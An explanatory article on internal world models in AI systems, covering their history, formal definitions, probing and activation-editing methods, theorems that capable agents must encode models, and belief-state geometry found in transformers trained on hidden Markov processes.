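# Internal predictive models in AI systems and the training that produces them

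## What counts as an internal predictive model

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training gradually changes the weights until the function's outputs come close to the desired ones, and nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. A network that predicts the next word of a text or picks moves in a game may therefore rely on memorised cases and shortcuts, or it may contain a structure that represents the process behind its data, for example by tracking the current position of the pieces on a board, and compute its answers from that. Such a structure is an internal model, which most researchers call a "world model". The difference shows when conditions change, because a shortcut that works on familiar data can fail on data that look almost the same.

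Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds it applied to predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) recall heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. Part of the confusion is that engineers also use the term for predictive components they build on purpose. Whether a network develops such a structure when its designers did not build one in is a separate question, and a video generator called a "world model" does not necessarily contain one.

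### Early history

The idea of an internal predictive model predates artificial intelligence. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives there and react to situations before they arose. By a model Craik meant any physical system with "a similar relation-structure to that of the process it imitates". Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers, fits this definition because it adds up oscillations so that its output follows the height of the water, even though it looks nothing like the sea. In the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* (1990), the model was a neural network. This "model network" learned to predict an agent's next input, including special inputs for pain and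 pleasure, from its last input and action. Training then propagated the predicted pain back through the model to adjust the weights of a second network, the controller. *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (Thrun, Möller and Linden, 1990), presented at the same conference, described a similar planner.

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought it a mistake to build robots around internal models of the world. "The world is its own best model", Brooks wrote, because it is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot only has to sense it properly and often enough. Brooks's robot Allen avoided obstacles without a floor plan. It treated every sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance, added up the forces and moved in the resulting direction. The objection still has force, since competent behaviour may come from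 sensing and simple rules alone, although Conant and Ashby (1970) had already concluded in their "good regulator" theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

### The networks and their training

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, or single moves in a game record) and gives each position a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position use information from earlier positions, a small network transforms the result, and the layer adds its output to the existing vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and Li and colleagues liken it to scratch paper. A network's activations are all the numbers it computes on a given input. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but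 the activations change with every input, so anything that tracks the current situation must be in the activations.

The transformer computes a probability for each possible next token from the last position's vector. Next-token prediction trains it with a penalty of $-\log p$ at each position, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. Training includes no separate description of the situation behind the sequence. But text is full of events, actions and consequences, and Zhu points out that the same objective can therefore teach a network what people do in a situation or what happens as a result, depending on the context and the next token.

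In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and adjusts its policy, the rule that maps its observations to actions, to collect more reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent has a component that predicts the environment, which it can use to compare candidate actions in simulation. In model-free reinforcement learning, the agent has no such built-in component and learns a policy, or estimates of future reward, directly from experience. The term "model-free" refers only to what the engineers built, so it doesn't rule out a model that formed in the network during training.

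### State, transition and look-ahead

Li and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera films a living room, and a network turns the images into motor commands. Somewhere in between, the network may represent a simplified floor plan with the robot's position on it.

- If the activations encode that position, the network has a **state representation**, the part of an internal model that encodes how things are now.
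- If the network also encodes what follows from a given position and command (half a metre forward from the sofa ends at the wall), it has a **transition model**.
- If it computes the results of possible commands before it issues one, it performs **look-ahead**.

A robot can locate itself and follow a fixed habit for each location without predicting where the habit leads. It can also predict its next position well without ever chaining predictions together. Look-ahead, however, depends on such predictions. Thrun, Möller and Linden built a simple form of it by feeding the state predicted for the first action of a plan into another copy of the model network, together with the second action, and so on through all N actions. This produced N reward predictions, and they improved the plan by gradient descent through the whole chain.

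Engineered systems often keep the three functions separate. *Representation World Model* (2026), a paper from Tsinghua University, describes a typical design that encodes states in one space, predicts changes with a separate function and plans by sampling and search. The paper instead proposes combining all three in the geometry of a single space. Researchers therefore can't assume that a trained network has a separate component for each function.

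A camera rarely shows the whole room, so an ideal predictor usually needs a belief state, which is a summary of the past that keeps all the information relevant to predicting the future. Zhu defines it as the probability of each possible state given all observations and actions so far.

Two more robot vacuums clean the same room. One has a lookup table, which lists a motor command for every sequence of camera pictures that came up in training. The other has a set of heuristics, local rules that give the right output in some cases without representing the state that makes it right, such as "turn left when a dark edge fills the right half of the picture" and "reverse when the carpet fringe appears". All three robots may issue the same commands and clean the room equally well until somebody moves the sofa. The table then has no entry for the new pictures, and the heuristics fail wherever they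 relied on the dark edge being the sofa. The robot with a floor plan may still clean well if it updates the plan from what the camera shows.

*LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a network that had learned to play the video game Breakout, in which the player bats a ball at bricks with a paddle. When researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels, the network's play collapsed. It had apparently learned patterns of pixels, not the concepts of ball and paddle that an observer would have credited it with. Good performance on familiar inputs is therefore weak evidence for an internal model, and Li and colleagues don't count it as evidence at all. They note that one could write a program that predicts every board position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say the program had a model of the game.

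The same essay describes a range of models, from a lookup table to a full simulation, that Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, proposed using the solar system as an example. A lookup table contains answers to a fixed list of questions. A map of the planets also shows which one is nearest the Sun, but not where they will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows tomorrow's positions, but not what would happen if the Sun were five per cent heavier. A gravitational simulator can show that too. In the terms used above, the map is a state representation, while the orrery and the simulator are both transition models, though the simulator covers far more situations. Saying that a network "has a world model" is therefore not very informative without naming the questions that the model can be used to answer.

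### A definition that experiments can test

Li and colleagues wanted a definition that an experimenter could check. They start from a world $W$ and an observation function $\alpha$ that turns the world into input data $X$; for the vacuum, $W$ is the real living room and $\alpha$ is the camera. The network is a function $f$ from $X$ to outputs $Y$. Cut it at some intermediate point, so that $f_1$ runs from the input to the activations $Z$ and $f_2$ runs from $Z$ to the output. In a transformer, $Z$ can be the vectors at all positions after a given layer. The activations contain a world model $M$ if there are two functions, $\varphi$ from the world to $M$ and $g$ from the activations to $M$, such that

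$$\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha .$$

We can get the dot on the floor plan directly from the real room, or we can run the camera image through the first half of the network and use $g$ to read the dot off the activations. If both methods always give the same dot, the network's computation passes through a space from which $g$ recovers a simplified state of the world. In practice, the two dots only have to match closely.

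Both $\varphi$ and $g$ must be simple. Otherwise the definition is empty, because one could call the output of any function of the activations the model. Simple usually means linear for $g$, but for $\varphi$ it often has to mean something that a person can describe, which is a vaguer criterion, as Li and colleagues concede.

Three further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no comparably simple function recovers it straight from the input. For example, if we count how often words appear near each other in a large body of text, a linear projection of the counts already gives a rough picture of social categories and geography, with countries standing in similar relations to their capitals. A network that received these counts as input and contained such a map would not have learned it. A language model receives text rather than counts, so a map found in one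 may still qualify as learned, but it has to be better than the map the counts give. Li and colleagues add a mathematical example. By a theorem of Floris Takens, if we record a single quantity from a system with $n$ dimensions, then under mild conditions, windows of $2n+1$ successive readings already contain a smooth copy of the full system's behaviour.

A model is *emergent* only if no simple function recovers it from the output. If engineers train the vacuum to announce its coordinates, finding coordinates in its activations is no surprise, since the task all but forces them to be there. (The word has nothing to do here with abilities that appear suddenly during training.)

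The *causal* condition is that the rest of the network uses the model to produce its output. The activations might consist of two parts, with a perfect floor plan in one, while the rest of the network uses only the other. The floor plan would then explain nothing about the robot's movements, and editing it would not change them. In the strongest version of the condition, the model completely determines the output. Li and colleagues expect that only for artificial tasks and accept a weaker version, in which the model determines some aspect of the output. Their example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. Holding that neuron at zero during generation produced negative reviews and holding it at one produced positive ones, although the neuron alone could not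 determine the next character.

### The definition from reinforcement learning

Nothing in these criteria concerns what happens after an action; Li and colleagues leave that to future work. Reinforcement learning researchers put it at the centre. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, write $P_{ss'}(a)$ for the probability that state $s'$ follows when an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. A world model is then any approximation $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ with bounded error:

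$$|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)| \le \epsilon .$$

A robot vacuum that encodes its position but has no estimate of where a left turn leads could satisfy Li and colleagues' definition, but it would not meet the one used here. Richens and colleagues recover an approximate world model from an agent's choices alone, whatever its architecture, so they would count an enormous lookup table as containing a world model if it chose well for enough different goals. Li and colleagues would reject the table because their definition concerns how a system works inside, rather than what information its behaviour carries. A good deal of the apparent disagreement in the field comes from this difference.

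*From Tokens to States* (2026) shows that every language model also fits the formalism trivially if the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. This holds whether or not the network represents anything the text is about. The survey *World Models* (2026) has a stricter standard. It requires that the model can be run forward over many steps and that its predictions inform decisions.

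### Probes, interventions and superposition

A probe is a simple function, usually linear, that researchers train to read a chosen fact from a network's activations. For the vacuum, they would record the activations at a few thousand known positions, fit a linear function from activations to coordinates, and test it at other known positions. If the function predicts those positions well, the activations contain the position in a form that is easy to extract.

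A successful probe shows that a linear function can recover the position from the network's activations. It does not show that the network uses the position, because a linear function on a space of thousands of dimensions is flexible enough to find some simple fact that the rest of the network ignores. It also does not show that the network worked out the position. To test this, Li and colleagues recommend a control from earlier work on probing, which replaces the first half of the network with a random function and trains the probe again. If the new probe does just as well, the original probe's success is due to the data rather than the network's computation. A probe for the current position is also no evidence of a transition model or of look-ahead. A failed probe is inconclusive too, since the network may encode the position in a form that a linear function cannot read.

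Researchers can test whether a system uses its internal model by editing the activations during a run to encode a different state, then checking whether the output changes to match. For example, they might change a robot's encoded position from the window to the door while its camera still shows the window. If the motors then respond as they would at the door, the encoded position was controlling them. This test is harder in transformers, because several layers may read and update the model. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, editing one layer had some effect, but editing several layers worked better. Li and colleagues suggest that after a single edit, information about the true board still enters from unedited positions. A weak result may therefore reflect a poor edit rather than an unused model.

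Superposition complicates both methods. A vector with $d$ numbers has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, but a network can store more than $d$ features if their directions overlap. For example, if three features lie in a plane with unit vectors 120 degrees apart, activating one at full strength gives a measurement of $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ along each of the others instead of zero. In a space of thousands of dimensions the overlaps can be far smaller, and they do little harm as long as few features are active at once. Still, a probe for one feature can pick up traces of others, and an edit meant for the robot's position may also disturb features whose directions overlap with it.

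### Modular and heterogeneous models

The vacuum has so far had one floor plan or none, but a real network may well have something in between. An internal model is modular if its parts each cover one piece of the world and work largely independently, such as one part for the layout of the room, one for the battery and one for the cat. Neuroscientists have long proposed that the brain has internal models of this kind. Kawato and Cortese (2021), in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*, describe the principle as divide and conquer, with many small models that each handle a manageable piece of the problem. An internal model is heterogeneous if its parts differ in kind or quality. For example, a robot might have an accurate plan of the living room, a memorised route through the hall and a crude rule for the stairs.

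Li and colleagues use the related term *local* world model for one that explains a network's output only for some states of the world. They speculate that local models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems, and they allow that many networks combine a world model with heuristics. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* goes further and describes today's generative systems as having "bags of heuristics", disconnected rules of thumb that may even contradict each other. A model in many parts can still be coherent, though. Suppose one part of a robot vacuum plans routes and another avoids the cat. The vacuum's model is consistent if both parts put the door in the same place. If they put it in different places, the vacuum may still clean the room every day but fail at a task that needs both parts at once.

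## Proofs that capable agents must encode a model

A proof could show that every agent above a certain level of skill must contain a model, while a probe can only show that a particular network contains one. The best-known attempt at such a proof is the good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970. A good regulator here is one that makes the outcome as predictable as possible, that is, minimizes the outcome's entropy. Richens and colleagues point out that, even under several strong assumptions, the theorem shows only that such a regulator needs a deterministic policy, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state. The conclusion that the regulator must model the system comes from interpreting this mapping from states to actions as a model.

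A policy can pass this test without containing any information about the system. Suppose a robot vacuum has a command that sends it back to its dock from anywhere in the flat, and the outcome to regulate is its position. A robot that issues this command in every state always ends up in the same place. This makes it a perfect regulator, so its policy counts as a model of the flat. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) describes the same pitfall and adds that constant policies stop working once a task takes several coordinated steps.

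Francis and Wonham proved the internal model principle for linear control systems in 1976. Under this principle, a controller that completely cancels a persistent disturbance, even when the machine's properties drift a little, must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance. If the disturbance is constant, such as the pull of a floor that slopes steadily to the left, the copy is an integrator, a component that adds up past errors and holds its value once the error is zero. If the disturbance oscillates, the controller needs an oscillator of the same frequency. The principle concerns exact cancellation in linear systems, so it does not apply to an agent that performs many different tasks imperfectly.

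Decision theory also has theorems of this kind. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms of rationality behaves as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs. But those beliefs don't have to be true. Richens and colleagues note that one may even be able to fit beliefs and a utility function to a policy that picks actions at random. A proof that an agent's policy reflects the actual world has to start from the agent's success in that world.

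### Reading probabilities from choices

Richens and colleagues assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. The transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$ never change. A goal requires certain states or actions to occur now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can be combined in a fixed order or as alternatives, and the depth $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, through a series of actions that each have to work, or find an engineer and report the fault. The better choice depends on how likely the repair is to succeed, so a competent robot's choice reveals something about that likelihood.

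The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal up to depth $n$, its probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable probability. The failure rate $\delta$ is a form of regret, which measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible performance. If the best possible policy achieves some goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time.

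The proof turns the robot's choice between alternatives into a measuring instrument. Suppose we want to know the probability $P$ that a robot vacuum at the edge of a carpet gets onto it when it drives forward. We give the robot a goal that involves ten attempts, with a return to the edge after each, and offer it two ways to succeed:

- If its first action is a left turn, it succeeds if at most $k$ of the ten attempts work.
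- If its first action is a right turn, it succeeds if more than $k$ of them work.

The robot can't influence how the attempts turn out, so a competent one makes the turn that matches the more likely outcome. We repeat the question for each $k$ from 0 to 10. If the true $P$ is 0.7, the chance of at most six successes is 0.35 and the chance of at most seven is 0.62. An optimal robot therefore turns right up to $k = 6$ and left from $k = 7$, and dividing the switching point by the number of attempts gives the estimate $7/10$. The estimate uses only the robot's first turns, so nobody has to watch the attempts on the carpet. A robot with $\delta = 0.1$ has to switch at the same point. With $\delta = 0.5$ it may switch at six, seven or eight, so the estimate can be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

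Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, since each attempt takes two sub-goals and the first turn adds one. In terms of depth, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. Greater depth can also make up for a lack of skill. The bound is also about 0.07 for an agent with $\delta = 0.9$, which may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, if it maintains that rate up to depth 901.

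For rare events, the bound can be larger than the probability being estimated. With $P = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.1$ and depth 101, it is about 0.015. The event probably won't happen in fifty attempts, so the robot may make the same choices as if it were impossible. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the robot's policy takes into account a rare event such as a fall down the stairs.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each of eleven amounts of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps, and gave the procedure access only to the agents' choices. With goals of depth up to 50, the mean error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents with 10,000. At every level of experience, the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case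 failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The error still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

However, these agents had a built-in model. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used the estimates to plan. The test therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent's behaviour when the agent has one. It is not evidence that a model-free agent would form one.

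A second theorem concerns agents that only have to reach a target on the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach the target, but not how likely. To prove that this makes a difference, Richens and colleagues consider a world in which all actions have the same effect. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so an observer can't narrow down any of the probabilities by watching the agent. Brooks's robot Allen, which steered away from sonar echoes from moment to moment, was close to being an agent with only next-step goals, so its success without a floor plan is compatible with the first theorem.

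### How much competence the proofs need

The first theorem requires the same failure rate for every goal up to depth $n$. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that this is unrealistic. They prove that, for any failure rate below 1, a suboptimal deterministic agent without memory will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. For example, suppose an agent is one per cent less likely than the best policy to get a certain step right. If a goal requires that step 69 times in a row, the agent's chance of success is less than half the best achievable.

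This weakens Richens and colleagues' conclusion that any fixed failure rate below 1 yields an arbitrarily accurate model if the goals are deep enough. For an imperfect agent without memory, the failure rate doesn't stay fixed as the goals get deeper. The theorem still holds, because it applies to each depth separately and also covers agents with memory. The proof also requires less competence than the theorem assumes, since estimating one transition probability requires competence only at the series of either-or goals for that transition.

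Lu and colleagues replace the single guarantee with a separate one for each transition. If the agent has a failure rate $\delta$ below one half on goals that depend on one transition alone, the error for that transition is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P) .$$

With $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 100$, this comes to about 0.037, half of what the earlier formula gives. The second term does not shrink with depth, so the improvement is limited to small failure rates and moderate depths. To decide which transitions qualify, the method compares the agent's choices with the true probability, which someone must already know from a simulator or recorded data, so it can be used to check what an agent has learned but not to discover how an unknown environment works.

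In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the audit, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The agent took near-optimal routes to the key and the door, but it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops when its task was to write on the paper. Its model's accuracy thus varied between transitions, which a single worst-case figure would have hidden. Like the agents in the earlier test, it planned with a built-in model that it had learned from random walks.

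Nayebi relaxes the requirement in another way, by averaging the regret over all the either-or goals. The proof treats the first action as a bet. Suppose one side of the bet has a 75 per cent chance of success and the other 25 per cent. An agent that chooses the worse side with probability $w$ has a regret of $\tfrac{2}{3}w$, so a regret of 0.1 means that it makes the wrong choice 15 per cent of the time. If the two sides are nearly even, a wrong choice costs almost nothing, and low regret is uninformative. The general result depends on how lopsided a bet must be before it counts as informative. If we set that limit at 75 to 25, and if $n$ now stands for the number of attempts, the mean error over all transitions is at most about

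$$\frac{1.73}{\sqrt{n}} + 1.5\,\bar{\delta} ,$$

plus a term of order $1/n$, where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average regret. An agent can therefore fail badly at a few goals without making the guarantee worthless. In return, more attempts improve the guarantee only up to a point, because the term with $\bar{\delta}$ remains.

This result also covers agents that choose at random, as does a theorem in Cifuentes (2026), *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. The theorem keeps the worst-case requirement but needs $\delta$ to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin for every either-or goal still achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, and its choices contain no information. Randomness also loosens the bound. For $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and depth 101, the maximum error is 0.12 instead of 0.07.

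Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. Any of 968 sequences of successes and failures satisfies the goal "at most seven successes in ten attempts". For deterministic agents, a choice between two fixed sequences is enough, such as $r$ successes in a row or $s$ failures in a row. The agent's choice shows, at least approximately, whether $P^r$ or $(1-P)^s$ is larger, and varying $r$ and $s$ narrows down $P$ with an error of order $\log n / n$. The proof therefore applies to agents with a much narrower range of skills than the original theorem describes.

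### When the agent cannot see the whole state

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent would have to learn if it saw only part of the state. Cifuentes proves that an observer can still recover the transition probabilities, even if every state looks the same to the agent. This odd result depends on two features of the goals. They set no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually complete all its attempts, and only its first action requires any knowledge. They also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without any sign that it has done so. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead, because an agent could then be optimal in a world where everything looks alike without knowing any of the probabilities. The result might also fail if the agent were penalized for slowness.

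Nayebi defines the tasks by what the agent can observe. Each test consists of a sequence of actions and the observations that count as success, such as "turn left, drive forward and see the dock". Before the actions begin, the agent bets for or against success. An agent with low average regret must usually bet on the right side when the odds are not close to even.

This falls short of a full predictive model, because the best bet of this kind depends only on which outcome is more likely. It is the same whether the robot has a 60 or a 90 per cent chance of seeing the dock. Nayebi constructs two environments, each with four hidden states, in which some of the probabilities differ but the optimal bets are the same on every possible test, so such bets cannot distinguish the two environments.

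Bets with a threshold can be used to estimate the event's probability. The agent chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and the experimenter repeats the question for $K$ evenly spaced chances between 0 and 1. The share of lotteries that the agent turns down is the estimate. Varying $k$ served the same purpose in the carpet example. The mean squared error is at most $2\bar{\delta} + 1/(4K^2)$, where $\bar{\delta}$ is the agent's average regret. With ten lotteries and no regret, this corresponds to a typical error of at most 0.05. An average regret of 0.01 raises this bound to 0.15, so the method guarantees precise estimates only when the agent's regret is very low.

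The betting argument also leads to a theorem about memory. Suppose the camera shows the same blank wall in the hall and in the bedroom. In the hall, turning left and driving forward brings the dock into view 80 per cent of the time, and in the bedroom only 20 per cent. If the robot's memory is in the same state in both rooms, it has to bet in the same way in both, and any gain in one room is a loss in the other. Its average regret on this test is 0.375 whatever it does. Low regret is therefore impossible unless the robot's memory distinguishes the rooms. In general, Nayebi shows that an agent with low regret must keep apart histories that call for opposite and confident predictions. This is part of what a belief state does, but the theorem requires it only for distinctions that the tests depend on. An agent may merge any two histories whose difference never affects a bet. (A corollary extends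 the argument to modular memory, which matters for whether a network has one model or many parts.)

### Agents with a single reward

Many reinforcement learning agents maximise a single reward and don't take goals as input. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider the either-or goals of the earlier proofs unnatural. They calculate how much information an optimal policy for a single reward contains about its environment.

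Let $n$ now be the number of states and $m$ the number of actions. A deterministic policy without memory assigns one of $m$ actions to each of $n$ states, so there are $m^n$ such policies. The observer starts out treating all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. If we swap the effects of two actions in some state, the optimal policy changes to match, so by symmetry each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Ties between policies have probability zero, so learning which policy is optimal leaves $1/m^n$ of the possibilities and provides exactly $n \log m$ bits of information. This holds for any non-constant reward that depends on the state, whether the agent maximises a discounted sum, a total over a fixed period or a long-run average.

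For 20 states and 5 actions, the result is about 46 bits. An environment of that size has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, and 46 bits would be enough to write down about seven of them to two decimal places. It is also exactly the amount needed to write down the policy, so a table with one action for each of the 20 states contains everything the theorem requires. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about how an agent stores this information. They prove the theorem only for optimal agents and leave imperfect ones to future work.

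The calculation also applies to a reward that the agent collects after a single step, provided that the agent might start in any state. This is consistent with the theorem that agents with immediate goals need no model, because a policy can carry information about the environment even when an observer can't use it to bound any single transition probability. For example, learning that a left turn is the best action in some state rules out many combinations of probabilities without limiting any one of them.

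### What has to be inside the network

The proof in *General agents need world models*, by Richens and colleagues, gives a procedure for converting an agent's answers to many questions into a table of probabilities. It does not identify a component that an engineer could locate, although "need" in this conference title and "contain" in the paper's other title both suggest one. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that the proof shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model for anything, such as planning.

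That is why even a lookup table can count as containing a model. With 20 states, 5 actions and goals of 50 attempts, there are 2,000 possible transitions and 51 values of $k$ for each. A list of about 100,000 left-or-right answers would cover every question in the procedure. Besides that list, the agent would need only a set of routes between states to carry out the attempts. The list would be impractically long for a realistic environment, so a network with a limited number of weights probably has to store the information more compactly, and a model is one way to do that. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes a size limit that none of these theorems includes.

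Richens and colleagues also argue that the model must be in the network's activations, since the policy is a function of them. This is true of the activations for all goals taken together. On any single run, though, the network has to produce only one action for one goal, and its activations may encode only whether a transition is likely to succeed more than seven times in ten. A probe for transition probabilities could therefore fail on an agent that meets every condition of the theorem. Conversely, an agent with an accurate model may plan badly, so a probe could find a model that isn't evident from the agent's choices.

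Even a complete set of transition probabilities describes only one fixed environment. A robot vacuum that still cleans well after somebody moves the sofa has adapted to a change in its environment, which is a different skill from pursuing many goals in the same one. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model. According to Richens and colleagues, a causal model takes strictly more knowledge than transition probabilities, because the probabilities generally don't reveal which of two simultaneous variables influences the other. Nayebi proves that transition probabilities also leave counterfactual questions open. For example, knowing exactly how often the robot gets stuck after a left turn and after a right turn isn't enough to determine whether it would have got stuck today if it had turned the other way.

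The competence assumption is hard to check for real systems. A household robot would have to be competent at goals like "drive onto the carpet fifty times and succeed at most 35 times", in an environment where someone can calculate the best achievable success rate. Some recent reinforcement learning agents accept arbitrary goals in linear temporal logic, the notation the proofs use, and Richens and colleagues suggest trying the procedure on them. If an agent accepts only one kind of task, researchers have to look inside the network instead, which is how they found planning in model-free agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

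## Belief states in networks trained on artificial sequences

Nobody can write down the process that produced ordinary text, so nobody can say what an ideal predictor would remember after a given sentence. With artificial data, researchers can calculate this. They design a small random process, train a network only on its output, and use probability theory to work out the belief state an ideal predictor would have after every possible sequence. They can do the calculation before training the network, so comparing the results with the network's activations tests a prediction made in advance.

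The artificial sequences usually come from a hidden Markov model, which has a few hidden states, moves between them at random with fixed probabilities, and emits a token at each step with probabilities that depend on the state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, stress that prediction involves two kinds of inference. A network has to learn the probabilities that govern the process, which it does during training. For each new sequence, it also has to infer from the tokens so far which state the process is probably in.

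### One belief update in full

Suppose a robot vacuum cleans a carpeted bedroom and a tiled hall. Each minute it changes rooms with probability 0.2. Its floor sensor then logs C for carpet or T for tile, and is right 90 per cent of the time. The robot is equally likely to start in either room, and we see only the log.

The first letter is C. The probability that the robot is in the bedroom and logs C is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability that it is in the hall and logs C is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Dividing both by their sum gives a belief of 0.9 for the bedroom and 0.1 for the hall.

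The second letter is T. The room may have changed since the first letter, so the probability of the bedroom falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 before we take the T into account. We then multiply each room's probability by the chance of a T in that room, which gives 0.74 × 0.1 = 0.074 for the bedroom and 0.26 × 0.9 = 0.234 for the hall. These add up to 0.308, the probability an ideal predictor would have given to T. Dividing both by 0.308 gives 0.24 for the bedroom and 0.76 for the hall.

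For any hidden Markov model, let $\eta$ be the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that a process in state $i$ moves to state $j$ and emits token $x$. The new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}} ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator is the sum we divided by. Order matters in this calculation. The log CT gives the bedroom a probability of 0.24, while TC gives it 0.76, so a predictor that only counted letters would do worse.

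We can plot the belief after each possible log as a point on a line from 0 to 1. After a C, the probability of the bedroom is between 0.715 and 0.970 whatever came before, and after a T it is between 0.030 and 0.285, so no points fall between 0.285 and 0.715. The range after a C narrows to 0.939–0.970 if the letter before it was also a C, and to 0.715–0.841 if it was a T, which leaves another gap. Every earlier letter splits the ranges again, and the result is a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. With three hidden states, the beliefs lie in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state.

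### The Mess3 experiment

Shai and colleagues used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. Each state has its own token, which it emits with probability 0.85, and it emits each of the other two with probability 0.075. The reachable beliefs about the hidden state, plotted as points in a triangle, form a fractal that is unlikely to appear in a network by accident.

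They trained a small transformer, with four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers, to predict the next token from up to ten earlier ones. They then ran all 88,572 possible input sequences through it, recorded the residual stream after the last layer, and used linear regression to fit a map $b \approx Wa + c$ from activations $a$ to beliefs $b$. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of 0.0004. The map has only 195 adjustable numbers, so the regression could not have placed each point individually.

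The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved along with the network's predictions. When Shai and colleagues fitted the map on a fifth of the data, it worked about as well on the rest. They also shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, which kept the target shape but broke its connection to the inputs. The regression then mapped every point to the centre of the triangle, so the method does not produce fractals from arbitrary activations.

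The result holds for recurrent networks as well as transformers. Recurrent networks read one token at a time and carry a state vector forward. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found the same geometry in three types of recurrent network, while networks with random weights gave a poor fit. The paper also tested two processes that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate. One of them has a compact description in the mathematics of a single quantum bit, although neither the data nor the networks are quantum, and its belief states lie in a disc. The trained networks' activations matched the disc much better than they matched an approximation built from ordinary states. Networks thus seem to learn the most compact summary that suffices for prediction, which need not be a list of probabilities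 for hidden states.

A good fit is weaker evidence when recent tokens already determine most of the belief. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on processes with four hidden states. A probe recovered the beliefs about as well from an untrained transformer as from a trained one. It did better still from a list of the last four tokens, with slightly lower error where tokens revealed the hidden state clearly and about a seventh of the error where they revealed little. The hidden state in these processes changes more often than in Mess3, so old tokens soon become irrelevant, and even random weights pass on recent tokens in some form. This probably explains the difference from Riechers and colleagues' result.

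### Does the network use the belief?

Shai and colleagues did not edit the activations, so their experiment left open whether the network used what the regression found. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this by editing the activations of the same trained network. Ordinary regression again recovered the fractal almost perfectly, but shifting the belief along the directions it had found barely changed the output.

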